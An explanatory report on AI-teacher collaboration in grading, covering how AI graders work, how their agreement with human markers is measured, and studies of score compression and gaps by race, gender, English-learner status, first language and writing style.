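# Bias and power disparities in AI-teacher collaboration on grading and assessment

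## How do teachers and AI share the work of grading?

An AI grader is any software that proposes or sets a score for student work. IBM introduced test-scoring machines in the 1940s, and automated essay scoring goes back to Project Essay Grade (PEG), which Ellis Page described in 1966. For a long time, schools that used such software got it through official purchasing. That changed in late 2022 with ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text. An LLM can read an essay and write a score or a comment, so a teacher can now paste in a pile of essays and have marks back within minutes, with or without the school's knowledge.

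Teachers have good reason to want AI's help with grading. Full-time lower secondary teachers spend an average of 4.6 hours a week on marking, according to the OECD's 2024 teacher survey, and 40 percent of teachers say that too much marking is a source of stress. But the OECD warns that automated grading may amplify racial, gender and socio-economic biases, and that teachers who hand over the marking may know less about what their students can do. How serious either problem is depends a good deal on which parts of grading involve AI and who decides the final grade.

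### One essay, from rubric to returned grade

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) studied essays that children in a US school district wrote in 2018. The fourth-grade task was to read some texts about crabs and then write an essay on what crabs are like and how they live.

Before students start writing, a teacher can ask an AI to draft the rubric, the criteria and levels used for scoring, or write it without AI. Huang and Wilson's rubric had six traits (development of ideas, organization, style, sentence fluency, word choice, and conventions), each worth 1 to 5 points, for a total of 6 to 30. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried a platform called Colleague AI in grades 8 to 12, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. Of the 13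 teachers who returned a survey, over 60 percent could use the AI's rubrics, mostly after minor changes, and none reported a major change.

After the student hands in the essay, the teacher may run it through a detector, software that estimates whether an AI wrote the text. The result can determine whether the essay gets a score, though the detector doesn't suggest one. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 806 US teachers of grades 6 to 12 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. In their report, *Hand in Hand*, 71 percent of the teachers said student use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether a student's work was the student's own.

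On Colleague AI, either the teacher or the student could start the grading, and in the median classroom the AI scored 92 percent of the submitted work. If the teacher allowed it, students saw the AI's comments and could revise and resubmit, which about 9 percent did. The teacher then reviewed the AI's output and returned a final grade and comments. Teachers tended to trust the comments more than the scores. One marine biology teacher thought the feedback fairly accurate, but the tool had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assessment worth 10 points. Of the surveyed teachers, though, only 57 percent found the comments clear and actionable, while 24 percent found them vague or unhelpful and 18 percent incorrect or misleading. Because the survey had 13 respondents and the software dates from 2025, these percentages are better evidence of the kinds of problems that can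 occur than of their frequency.

After the grade enters the student's record, AI may advise on the student as well as the essay. A teacher might ask a chatbot which children need extra help, or a school might use an early-warning system, software that predicts which students will fail or drop out and alerts staff. An unfair score on the crab essay can therefore affect later decisions about the child who wrote it.

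### What happens inside an AI grader

Older AI graders score essays by surface features, such as length, vocabulary and spelling, which software or a person can judge without following the argument. Human scorers first mark a large set of essays. The software measures features of each essay, such as the number of words and the length of the sentences, and a statistical procedure looks for the weights that best reproduce the human scores. In an invented example, the formula might start at 6 points, add 0.04 for every word, and subtract 0.5 for every misspelling per hundred words. A 200-word essay with four misspellings per hundred words would then get 6 + 8 − 2 = 12 points out of 30, whether or not its facts were correct.

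Current systems are much subtler than this. PEG now combines more than 800 linguistic features with deep learning, and its developers trained it on past essays from the same grades and similar tasks. It is still built to predict the scores humans would have given, so if those scorers graded some students more harshly, the model will tend to score them more harshly too.

An LLM can grade from a prompt written by a teacher or developer, without anyone fitting weights to local scores. Huang and Wilson tried three versions of a prompt on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. The simplest version contained the task, the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step. The second also told the model to act as an experienced rater who knows how third and fourth graders write. The third added five sample essays with their scores. Without samples, the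 model's standard for a 3 in organization comes from its general training and the wording of the rubric, and may not match what the school expects of nine-year-olds. Two teachers who use the same model with different prompts can also get different scores for the same essay. Developers can also fine-tune an LLM by training it further on essays that humans have scored, which partly returns to the older method and its dependence on the scorers.

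### Who goes first, and who decides

When AI grades alone, its score stands unless somebody complains. The stakes are low for a student who runs a draft through the software an hour or two before the teacher sees it, but much higher for an exam candidate.

In the second arrangement, teacher review, AI proposes a grade and a teacher accepts, changes or rejects it. People in the field often call this "human in the loop". Teacher review saves the most time when the teacher makes the fewest changes, which is also its weakness. A teacher who has already seen the AI's grade of 12 may give a grade closer to 12, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The teacher may also defer to the AI, accepting the 12 more readily because a computer produced it. Teachers do let some of the AI's errors through.

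The teacher can also grade first and have the AI check. If the two grades differ widely, the essay goes back for a second look. The AI's grade can't influence the teacher's first judgment, but the teacher still marks every essay, so most of the time saving is lost.

Some school systems do not allow AI in grading. In March 2026, New York City's schools ruled out AI for grading, student counseling and behavioral monitoring, according to ABC7 New York's *New York City schools announce AI guidelines for educators, school leaders* (2026). Fordham (2026), in *New guidance released on what AI can and can not do*, reports that the city also prohibits AI for other decisions, including placement, promotion and graduation. Teachers there may still use AI for lesson planning and similar tasks.

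Power over a grade includes setting the criteria, seeing the evidence and answering for the result, as well as making the final decision. Teachers in Tian and colleagues' pilot could edit or replace the rubric, yet an engineering teacher reported that the AI "took points off for things not in the rubric", so some of the criteria had come from elsewhere. The evidence is especially hard to see with PEG, because its model is proprietary and a teacher who gets a score of 12 cannot trace how 800 features produced it. An LLM will write out reasons for its score, but these may not be what produced it. A specialist quoted in Fortune (2025) argued that the final decision must stay with the educator and that students need a way to flag harsh or inconsistent grading. The teacher usually has to answer for the grade anyway. When eleventh graders in the pilot got warm comments and low scores for the same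 work, they asked their English teacher whether the grade was accurate.

Teachers carry this responsibility with little guidance. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from February and March 2026, in which 58 percent said they had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had some guidance on grading, 54 percent said it neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI this way. Teachers also do not always choose to have the tool. Laird and colleagues found that 24 percent of the teachers they surveyed said AI had automatically appeared in a product they already used.

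### How many teachers grade with AI

The broadest figures come from the OECD's 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers. *Teaching for today's world* reports that about 36 percent had used AI in their work during the previous year, and 26 percent of those users had assessed or marked student work with it. This implies that a little under one teacher in ten was grading with AI. The share of AI users who marked with it varied widely by country. It was at least half in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, North Macedonia, South Africa, Türkiye and Viet Nam, and 85 percent in Uzbekistan. The OECD defines AI broadly, including speech recognition and learning analytics as well as chatbots.

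Estimates of how many US teachers grade with AI vary widely. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 teachers, found that 16 percent grade with AI at least monthly, while 37 percent use it to prepare lessons. Laird and colleagues found that 45 percent had used AI grading tools during the same school year, 2024–25. Much of the difference probably comes from the surveys' questions and samples. Gallup asked how often teachers use AI to grade, while Laird and colleagues counted any use in the year and surveyed only teachers of older students, some of whom may have been thinking of quiz programs that mark multiple-choice answers. In a survey of 11,500 educators around the world by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, only 4 percent cited grading, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). Gallup's 16 percent seems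 the best guide to regular use in American classrooms in 2025.

Teachers' use of AI for grading may not have risen much since then. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) puts overall AI use among US educators at 59 percent, about the same as the 60 percent a year earlier. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reports a steady level. Teachers who already used AI could still have begun using it more for grading. Writing comments to families is a separate and perhaps more common use. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports that 39 percent of UK teachers used AI for school reports by autumn 2025.

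### Measuring agreement with a human

To test an AI grader, researchers compare its marks with a reference mark, usually one that a trained human gave. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays on which both marks are identical. It treats a miss by one point and a miss by four points alike, so most studies add quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). This measure squares each difference, so that a miss by one point counts 1, by two points 4, and by three points 9. It then compares the average with what would result if one dealt out the same marks to the essays at random:

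QWK = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference under random dealing)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than random dealing. Here are five invented essays on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Grader P | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 60% | .86 |
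| Grader Q | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 60% | .33 |

P and Q match the human equally often, but Q's misses are twice as large. The calculation gives 1 − 0.4/2.8 ≈ 0.86 for P and 1 − 1.6/2.4 ≈ 0.33 for Q. Both graders also show compression, marking strong work too low and weak work too high.

The two measures can look very different on the same data. Two human raters in Huang and Wilson's study reached a QWK of .91 although they gave the same total on only 28 percent of the essays. With 25 possible totals, near misses are common and cost little. The AI graders came out as follows:

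| Grader | QWK with rubric only | QWK with role and five sample essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .46 | .72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .43 | .60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .30 | .69 |
| PEG (no prompt) | .76 | .76 |

The prompt mattered more than the choice of model, and PEG, which was trained on similar essays, still outperformed all three models. The human benchmark is based on only the 57 essays that a second rater scored. Both raters were professionals with extensive training and constant monitoring, so ordinary teachers might well agree with each other less.

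### Why a gap in averages does not prove bias

An AI grader is biased against a group if it gives that group's work lower scores than equally good work by others. The obvious place to look is the raw group gap, the difference between two groups' average scores, but it can mislead in both directions. Take eight more invented essays, four from each of two groups:

| | Reference marks | Grader X | Grader Y |
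|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| Group B | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| Raw gap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional gap | | 0 | 1, against group A |

Grader X scores group B a full point lower on average, but it gives every essay exactly its reference mark. Grader Y looks fair because both groups get the same average, but an essay with a reference mark of 4 gets a 3 if it comes from group A and a 4 if it comes from group B. The conditional group gap is this difference in scores between groups whose work received the same reference mark.

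Real essays seldom match this neatly, so researchers use regression. Huang and Wilson predicted the size of the AI's error from the human score alone, then added whether the student was an English learner, meaning someone still learning English while being assessed in it. If the second prediction is clearly better, group membership helps predict the error even after accounting for the human score. But this test alone cannot show which group was disadvantaged.

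Compression can also do harm that the conditional gap doesn't measure. If an AI grader turns every 5 into a 4 and every 1 into a 2, essays with equal reference marks still get equal scores, but a group with many strong essays loses points and a group with many weak ones gains them. The conditional gap also depends on the accuracy of the reference marks. If the human scorers marked group B's essays a point too low, grader X has copied their mistake, and its conditional gap is still zero.

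## Do AI graders score some groups of students lower?

Several AI graders have given some groups of students lower scores than human markers did, usually by a fraction of a point. Which group scores lower depends on the grader. In 2024 GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, took more points off Asian American students' essays than off other students', whereas an older program from the American testing company ETS gave some East Asian test-takers higher scores than human markers did. The evidence on English learners is more consistent, and most of it shows a disadvantage for them. However, some of the best-known results compare only group averages, which isn't enough to distinguish bias from compression.

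Much of the American evidence comes from a single collection, PERSUADE, which holds more than 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Each essay has a human score from 1 to 6 and details of the student's gender, race and background. At least three research teams have tested AI graders on it, so their results are less independent than they may look.

### Race

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays, which students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. Their paper is an unpublished draft from June 2024, and The Hechinger Report published its main figures. GPT-4o was given the same scoring guide as the human raters but no sample essays, and neither GPT-4o nor the raters had information about students' race. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students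 each about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 instead of 4.3). Johnson and Zhang thought the extra penalty for Asian American students, roughly a quarter of a point, was not terribly large but too big to ignore.

These figures compare group averages rather than scores for essays with the same human mark. That matters because Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection. The human raters gave 732 essays a 6, but GPT-4o gave only three essays that score. Compressing scores this much lowers the average most for the group with the most top essays.

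A rough check using the published averages shows that compression alone could account for the Asian American gap. Human raters scored Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average (4.3 against 3.7), and GPT-4o scored them 0.4 above its own average (3.2 against 2.8). GPT-4o would produce these numbers if it added two-thirds of a point for every extra point the humans gave, whatever the student's race. Compression fits the other groups less well. Human raters score white students higher than Black students in PERSUADE, so compression should have lowered white students' scores more, yet GPT-4o scored both groups about 0.9 points below the human raters. Because the figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, this is only a hint that GPT-4o lowered Black students' scores by more than compression would explain.

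A second test of GPT-4o had different results. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had the model score about 5,200 held-out essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by US middle and high school students. The held-out essays had never been public, so their human scores could not have been in GPT-4o's training data. The researchers also gave the model more help than Johnson and Zhang had, with a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that earned it. This time GPT-4o's average for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average, meaning that chance could easily have produced the difference. The averages for Black, white and Hispanic students did differ significantly, but only by small amounts.

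In the largest gap Burleigh and colleagues found, the AI scored Black students an average of 0.71 standard deviations below Asian and Pacific Islander students (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). This gap isn't adjusted for essay quality, and the human raters had also scored Black students lower. They conclude that demographic bias was minimal. That may be right, but average scores can't establish whether the AI is biased, and Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing essays of equal quality next. They were more worried that GPT-4o gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s.

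Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, had already compared Black and white students with the same human scores, using a different model. They fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 language model, on part of PERSUADE, tested it on 10,356 other essays, and weighted the results to match the two groups on human score. XLNet still scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than white students. If a standard deviation is about one point, as is typical on a six-point scale, the same gap would result if one in fourteen Black students scored a point lower than white students with the same human score.

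The gap also varied by writing task. Black students scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than white students on an essay about summer projects and slightly higher on one about distance learning, although no difference within a single task was statistically significant. Across all tasks, Hispanic students scored 0.06 below white students and Asian students 0.07 above, but Kwako and Ormerod do not report either difference as significant. XLNet agreed with the human scores more closely (QWK of .86) than two human raters agreed with each other (about .75), so high overall agreement does not rule out a group gap. Kwako and Ormerod add that the human scores may themselves be biased, in which case XLNet could be more or less fair than it appears.

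XLNet tended to score Asian American students slightly high, while GPT-4o without examples tended to score them low. The Hechinger Report describes another grader that scored them high, which came from a 2021 coding competition and used BERT, an earlier language model. It gave Asian American students' answers on a reading comprehension test higher scores than humans did. The computer scientists who tested it could not explain why.

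One study of math assessment found no significant racial bias, but it was too small to detect any but a very large bias. In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* (2024), the nonprofit tutoring service UPchieve had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read transcripts of online tutoring sessions and estimate each student's score on STAR Math, a standardized test scored from 0 to 1400. It then compared the estimates with the students' real scores. Using test scores instead of human marks avoids the problem of biased markers, though a test can have biases of its own. Only 66 transcripts met the study's criteria, and the published statistics imply that about 46 of them entered the analysis, spread over five racial categories. The models' estimates were least favorable to Asian students, relative to white students, but with so few transcripts this could easily be chance.

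### Gender

Gender gaps are smaller, and several studies found no meaningful gap. Among students with the same human scores, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys. The gap favored girls in all fourteen writing tasks that Kwako and Ormerod could properly analyze, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Human raters had also scored girls higher on average, so XLNet slightly widened an existing gap.

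GPT-4o showed almost no gender gap. Burleigh and colleagues found a raw difference of only 0.08 standard deviations between boys and girls. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics after being shown three examples. Most of the gender comparisons, including those that took the human score into account, were not statistically significant, and the few significant differences were close to zero.

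### English learners and students from poorer families

Kwako and Ormerod found that, at equal human marks, XLNet scored English learners 0.10 standard deviations below other students, and students from low-income families 0.10 below their better-off peers. Neither gap was statistically significant, although both were larger than the Black-white gap, which was. The results for separate tasks suggest that these gaps still shouldn't be dismissed. In each of the eleven tasks with a full set of figures, English learners scored lower, by between 0.09 and 0.37 standard deviations, and low-income students also scored lower. Eleven results in the same direction would be rare if both directions were equally likely, although the results aren't fully independent because a single model scored all the tasks.

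The raw gaps in GPT-4o's scores on the ASAP 2.0 essays were 0.34 standard deviations for English learners and 0.38 for economically disadvantaged students. Burleigh and colleagues treat any gap under 0.5 as too small to matter in practice, and note that the human scores led to the same conclusions. But applying this threshold to a raw gap does little to show whether the grading is fair, because a gap of 0.34 might be due entirely to differences in essay quality, or not at all.

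Huang and Wilson offer the most direct comparison between an older grader and LLMs. English learners made up 32 percent of their third graders and 46 percent of their fourth graders. Every AI grader agreed less well with the human scores when an English learner had written the essay, even when the LLMs had the best of the three prompts:

| Grader | QWK, English learners | QWK, other students |
|---|---|---|
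| PEG | .69 | .80 |
| GPT-4o | .67 | .74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .61 | .71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .54 | .63 |

A group can have a lower QWK without receiving lower scores. QWK can also be lower because a group's marks are close together, since random marks would then be nearly right. Huang and Wilson therefore looked at the errors themselves. On a scale of 6 to 30, PEG's scores differed from the human scores by 0.69 points more for English learners than for other students. The three LLMs' errors were slightly smaller for English learners, but the difference was not significant.

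When Huang and Wilson took the human score into account, the results for PEG and the LLMs reversed. English-learner status no longer significantly predicted PEG's error, but it did predict the errors of all three LLMs. A plausible explanation is that PEG made bigger errors on weak essays, whoever wrote them, and that English learners wrote more of those. The LLMs seem to have scored English learners a little differently even at the same human score. But English-learner status explained only an extra 0.9 to 1.6 percent of the variation in the LLMs' errors, against 0.6 percent for PEG, so the contrast partly depends on where the cutoff for significance falls. The result also doesn't show whether the LLMs' errors raised or lowered English learners' scores.

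*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI grader widened the gap in top scores between English learners and other students. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on eighth graders' short answers to five questions from the California Science Test, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. The human raters gave English learners the top score less often than other students, and the model gave it to them even less often. The gap grew on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or between 3.4 and 9.0 percent of the original gap. Score compression is an unlikely cause, since it would normally bring the groups closer together.

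Wang and colleagues did not match students on their human scores, and they trained the model on only 1 percent of the available training answers to imitate a test with little data. Their result is more a warning for small testing programs than an estimate of what happens when a state trains a grader on hundreds of thousands of answers.

Yang and colleagues compared native and non-native speakers of English, a division that only partly matches English-learner status because a non-native speaker may be fluent. In a separate session, they had GPT-4o guess each writer's language background from the essay alone. When the guess was right, GPT-4o's scores differed from the human scores by 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones, and language background still helped predict the error after they controlled for the human score. When it guessed wrong or gave no answer, the differences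 were not significant. The finding concerns the size of the errors, so non-native writers may have received scores that were too high, too low or both. It also relies heavily on one topic, since 374 of the 561 essays by non-native speakers were about distance learning.

### First language in English exams

Exams for international students allow finer comparisons because the candidates come from many countries and all write in a foreign language. ETS has long used e-rater, an AI grader that relies on counts of text features, on some of its exams. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater tended to inflate the scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL).

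Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater with human raters on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. When they broke the scores down by gender, ethnicity and country, the averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater rated essays from mainland China much higher than humans did. Bridgeman and colleagues found this especially puzzling because Taiwan, where people speak the same language, showed no such difference, and neither did other Asian countries, so first language alone cannot explain it.

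These differences did not directly affect GRE scores, because ETS used e-rater as a check on the human score, with a set limit on how far the two could differ. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, report that this arrangement prevented harm to candidates' scores. Averaging the human and e-rater scores would have included part of the gap in candidates' results.

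A newer model showed the opposite pattern, scoring writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish higher than those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Gemma 3, a Google LLM that anyone can download, after fine-tuning it on 480 scored essays. The test used 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public version of these essays gives the human marks only as low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5), so Gayed compared writers within each band. The speakers of the four European languages scored higher in every band. On a scale of 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones.

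A third of a point can move many essays from one band to another. Of the essays that human raters put in the high band, Gemma also put 86 percent of those by German speakers there, but only 52 percent of those by Japanese speakers. It moved up 52 percent of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages, compared with 34 percent of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The results don't divide perfectly by region, however. Relative to their bands, Hindi speakers did nearly as well as French speakers, Italian speakers were about average, and Arabic speakers did as badly as Chinese speakers.

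It is uncertain how much of this is bias, because the groups' essays could differ in quality even within the same band. Human raters put 61 percent of the German speakers' essays in the high band, but only 17 percent of the Japanese speakers'. Within that band, the German speakers' essays may well have been better on average. If their true average was 4.6 and the Japanese speakers' was 4.3, a fair grader would show a gap of 0.3, about what Gayed found. Gayed acknowledges this and says settling it would take either the original ETS scores, which are not public, or a second human marking of a sample.

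An earlier study that Gayed discusses gives some support for a real effect. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model scored all four groups higher than the human raters did, with the largest gap, 0.29 standard deviations, for German speakers. Two different models thus favored German speakers, but both studies used essays from the same TOEFL collection, with the same coarse bands, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it first appears.

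Other tests for bias by first language found none. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, reports no bias by language, gender or task in its main set of texts, on which the human raters agreed strongly. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues that found no significant bias by gender or first language in GPT-4's scoring of short English essays.

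### How large the gaps are on the score scale

The studies use different scales, so the gaps are easier to compare as shares of each scale's full range. The XLNet conversion again assumes a standard deviation of one point.

| AI grader | Who scored lower | Gap | Share of scale | Equal reference marks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples (The Hechinger Report) | Asian American students, beyond other groups' loss | about 0.25 points | 5% | No |
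| XLNet (Kwako and Ormerod) | Black students, compared with white students | 0.07 SD | about 1% | Yes |
| XLNet (Kwako and Ormerod) | English learners (not significant) | 0.10 SD | about 2% | Yes |
| BERT (Wang and colleagues) | English learners, beyond the human gap | 0.003 to 0.028 points | 0.2% to 1.4% | No |
| Gemma 3 (Gayed) | East Asian-language writers, compared with European-language writers | 0.21 to 0.33 points | 4% to 7% | Within broad bands |

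The largest gaps come from the weaker comparisons. Where researchers matched students on the exact human score, the gaps shrink to 1 or 2 percent of the scale, much smaller than the general disagreement between LLMs and human graders. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English language assessments, puts that disagreement at 1.14 standard deviations, without breaking it down by group. For most individual students, an AI grader's ordinary inaccuracy will matter more than its bias. But bias against a group doesn't cancel out over many essays the way random errors tend to, and even a small bias can decide who passes when many students score near the pass mark.

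The most common gap is for English learners. XLNet and BERT both scored them lower relative to the human marks, and PEG was less accurate on their essays. This pattern would be stronger evidence if all the studies had compared students with the same human scores and found significant differences. XLNet's small gap between Black and white students has better statistical support, but it comes from one model and one collection of essays. For Asian American and East Asian writers, the direction of the gap varies by system. e-rater and the BERT grader scored some of them above the human marks. GPT-4o without examples scored Asian American students further below the human marks than other groups, while GPT-4o with examples showed no significant difference from the human average.

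A school therefore can't assume that a result for one AI grader will hold for another, or even for the same model with a new prompt. The commercial LLMs in these comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show which groups, if any, models released in 2026 score lower.

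## Why do AI marks differ between groups?

An AI grader can mark two groups differently without being told which students belong to which group. It may pull all marks toward the middle, which lowers marks most in a group with many strong writers. It may respond to the length or style of the writing, which can vary between groups. It may also detect signs of a student's background in the text, or reproduce the scoring patterns of the people who marked its training essays. Researchers have measured the first two causes directly in several recent models. The evidence for the other two is weaker.

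### Compression

Suppose an AI grader follows this invented rule:

AI mark = 60 + 0.5 × (human mark − 60)

Suppose an AI gives each essay a mark halfway between its human mark and 60. A group with a human average of 68 would fall to 64, and a group with an average of 58 would rise to 59, even though the same rule applies to both. The effect is harsher at grade boundaries. British universities usually give a First, the top class of degree, for marks of 70 and above. An essay would need a human mark of 80 to get one under this rule, so a group that earns many Firsts would lose most of them.

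Real AI graders do something similar. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from a Cambridge-led research project, compared AI and human marks on 761 psychology essays by 125 undergraduates at three universities. The AI graders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, all three marked several points lower than humans on essays with a human mark of 75, and several points higher on essays with a human mark of 50. The spread of the AI marks was also smaller, ranging from 47 percent of the human spread (Gemini on the Cambridge essays) to 82 percent (Claude on the Nottingham essays). The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, some of which described the usual distribution of marks and told the model to correct for its bias toward the middle. The marks were still compressed even with the best prompts.

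Part of this pattern would also appear with a second human marker. An essay with a 75 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one, so a second marker would tend to give it a little less. But this can't explain the narrower spread, because a second human marker's marks should be about as spread out as the first's.

Compression also appears in the scores that newer models give schoolchildren's essays. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 downloadable models on 1,000 essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection, scored from 1 to 6. Of the models' scores, 97 percent were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 percent of the human raters' scores. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that humans had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans had scored 1. Some models were harsh overall and others lenient, but all 18 compressed the scale. Two commercial models,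 Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the human scores about as well as two human raters agree with each other. However, they scored only 50 essays, perhaps four of which had a human score of 5 or 6, so this is little evidence of how they score the best work.

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) also found that, across 50 first-year bioscience essays, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant raised the marks of weak essays and lowered those of strong ones.

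AI marking doesn't always compress the range of marks, and sometimes the prompt causes the compression. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on marking short physics essays from Durham University. Without sample essays, the AI marks had a standard deviation of 11.0 points, compared with 6.1 for the human marks. With five marked sample essays in the prompt, the AI standard deviation fell to 4.3.

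Compression could therefore explain part of any raw gap against a high-scoring group, as with GPT-4o and Asian American students. Compression alone would not create a conditional gap, because the invented rule turns every 68 into a 64, whoever wrote the essay. A conditional gap would therefore point to another cause. Compression also normally brings groups closer together, so it is unlikely to have created the first-language gap that Gayed found.

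### What the three universities can show

OpRaise's headline figures differ sharply by university. The table gives results for a weighted average of the three models' marks. Band agreement is the share of essays that the AI and the human marker put in the same class (First, upper second, lower second, third or fail). Rank correlation measures how similarly they ordered the essays, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

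| University | Essays | Band agreement | Average difference, out of 100 | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | .61 | .65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | .42 | .50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | .33 | .36 |

The figures in the bottom row can't show bias against Manchester Metropolitan's students. Band agreement counts errors in both directions, so a low figure could reflect marks that were too generous. The universities also differed in several ways. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the Cambridge students wrote all their essays in supervised exam halls, Manchester Metropolitan's essays were all coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture.

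The researchers suspect that the range of marks explains the difference, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A narrow range makes band agreement easier, because if most essays deserve an upper second, a grader that gives every essay an upper second will usually be right. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the AI's ranking of essays was also closest to the human ranking at Cambridge, and a narrow range normally makes rankings harder to match. Perhaps exam essays are easier to compare than coursework from many different assignments, or perhaps Cambridge's markers were more consistent. The study can't separate these possibilities. It also relied on volunteers who contributed about six essays each, so it has far fewer independent writers than essays.

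The figures show that a university can't rely on an accuracy test done elsewhere. Testing for bias would mean measuring the conditional gap between groups of students at one university who answered the same question.

### Length, vocabulary and style

The second cause is reliance on surface features. OpRaise measured four kinds in each essay: length, variety of vocabulary, sentence complexity, and the use of connecting words and repeated topics to link ideas. All four had small but statistically significant relationships with the AI marks, and almost none with the human marks. Vocabulary had the strongest relationship, mainly because of Gemini and Claude. A student who makes a good argument in plain words could get a lower mark than one who makes the same argument in fancier words. If such students are more common in some groups, AI marks would differ between groups, but OpRaise didn't compare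 groups.

Rangel and Davalos found nearly the opposite for length. In their school essays, the human scores had a rank correlation of .73 with length, compared with .42 for the typical model. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth about 0.8 points lower. Both sets of AI graders tended to give longer essays higher marks, so the two results differ because the human markers did. Writing more may be an achievement for a 13-year-old, whereas undergraduates can all write a full-length essay. Compared with human marking, the same AI tendency could therefore hurt students who write briefly at a university and help them at a school.

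Neither study can show whether surface features caused the marks. Students with large vocabularies may also have better ideas, and human markers may have missed some of those ideas. An experiment avoids this problem by changing the style while keeping the content the same.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment in March 2026. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in math, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer in three ways, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and one imitating a non-native speaker ("We subtract 5 from both the sides"). Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the versions from 1 to 10. The researchers prompted the models to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, spelling, style or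 non-standard English.

They penalized it anyway in the essays. The table shows the average number of points each change cost:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language had a standard deviation of less than half a point, so nearly every essay must have lost about two points. In math and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant.

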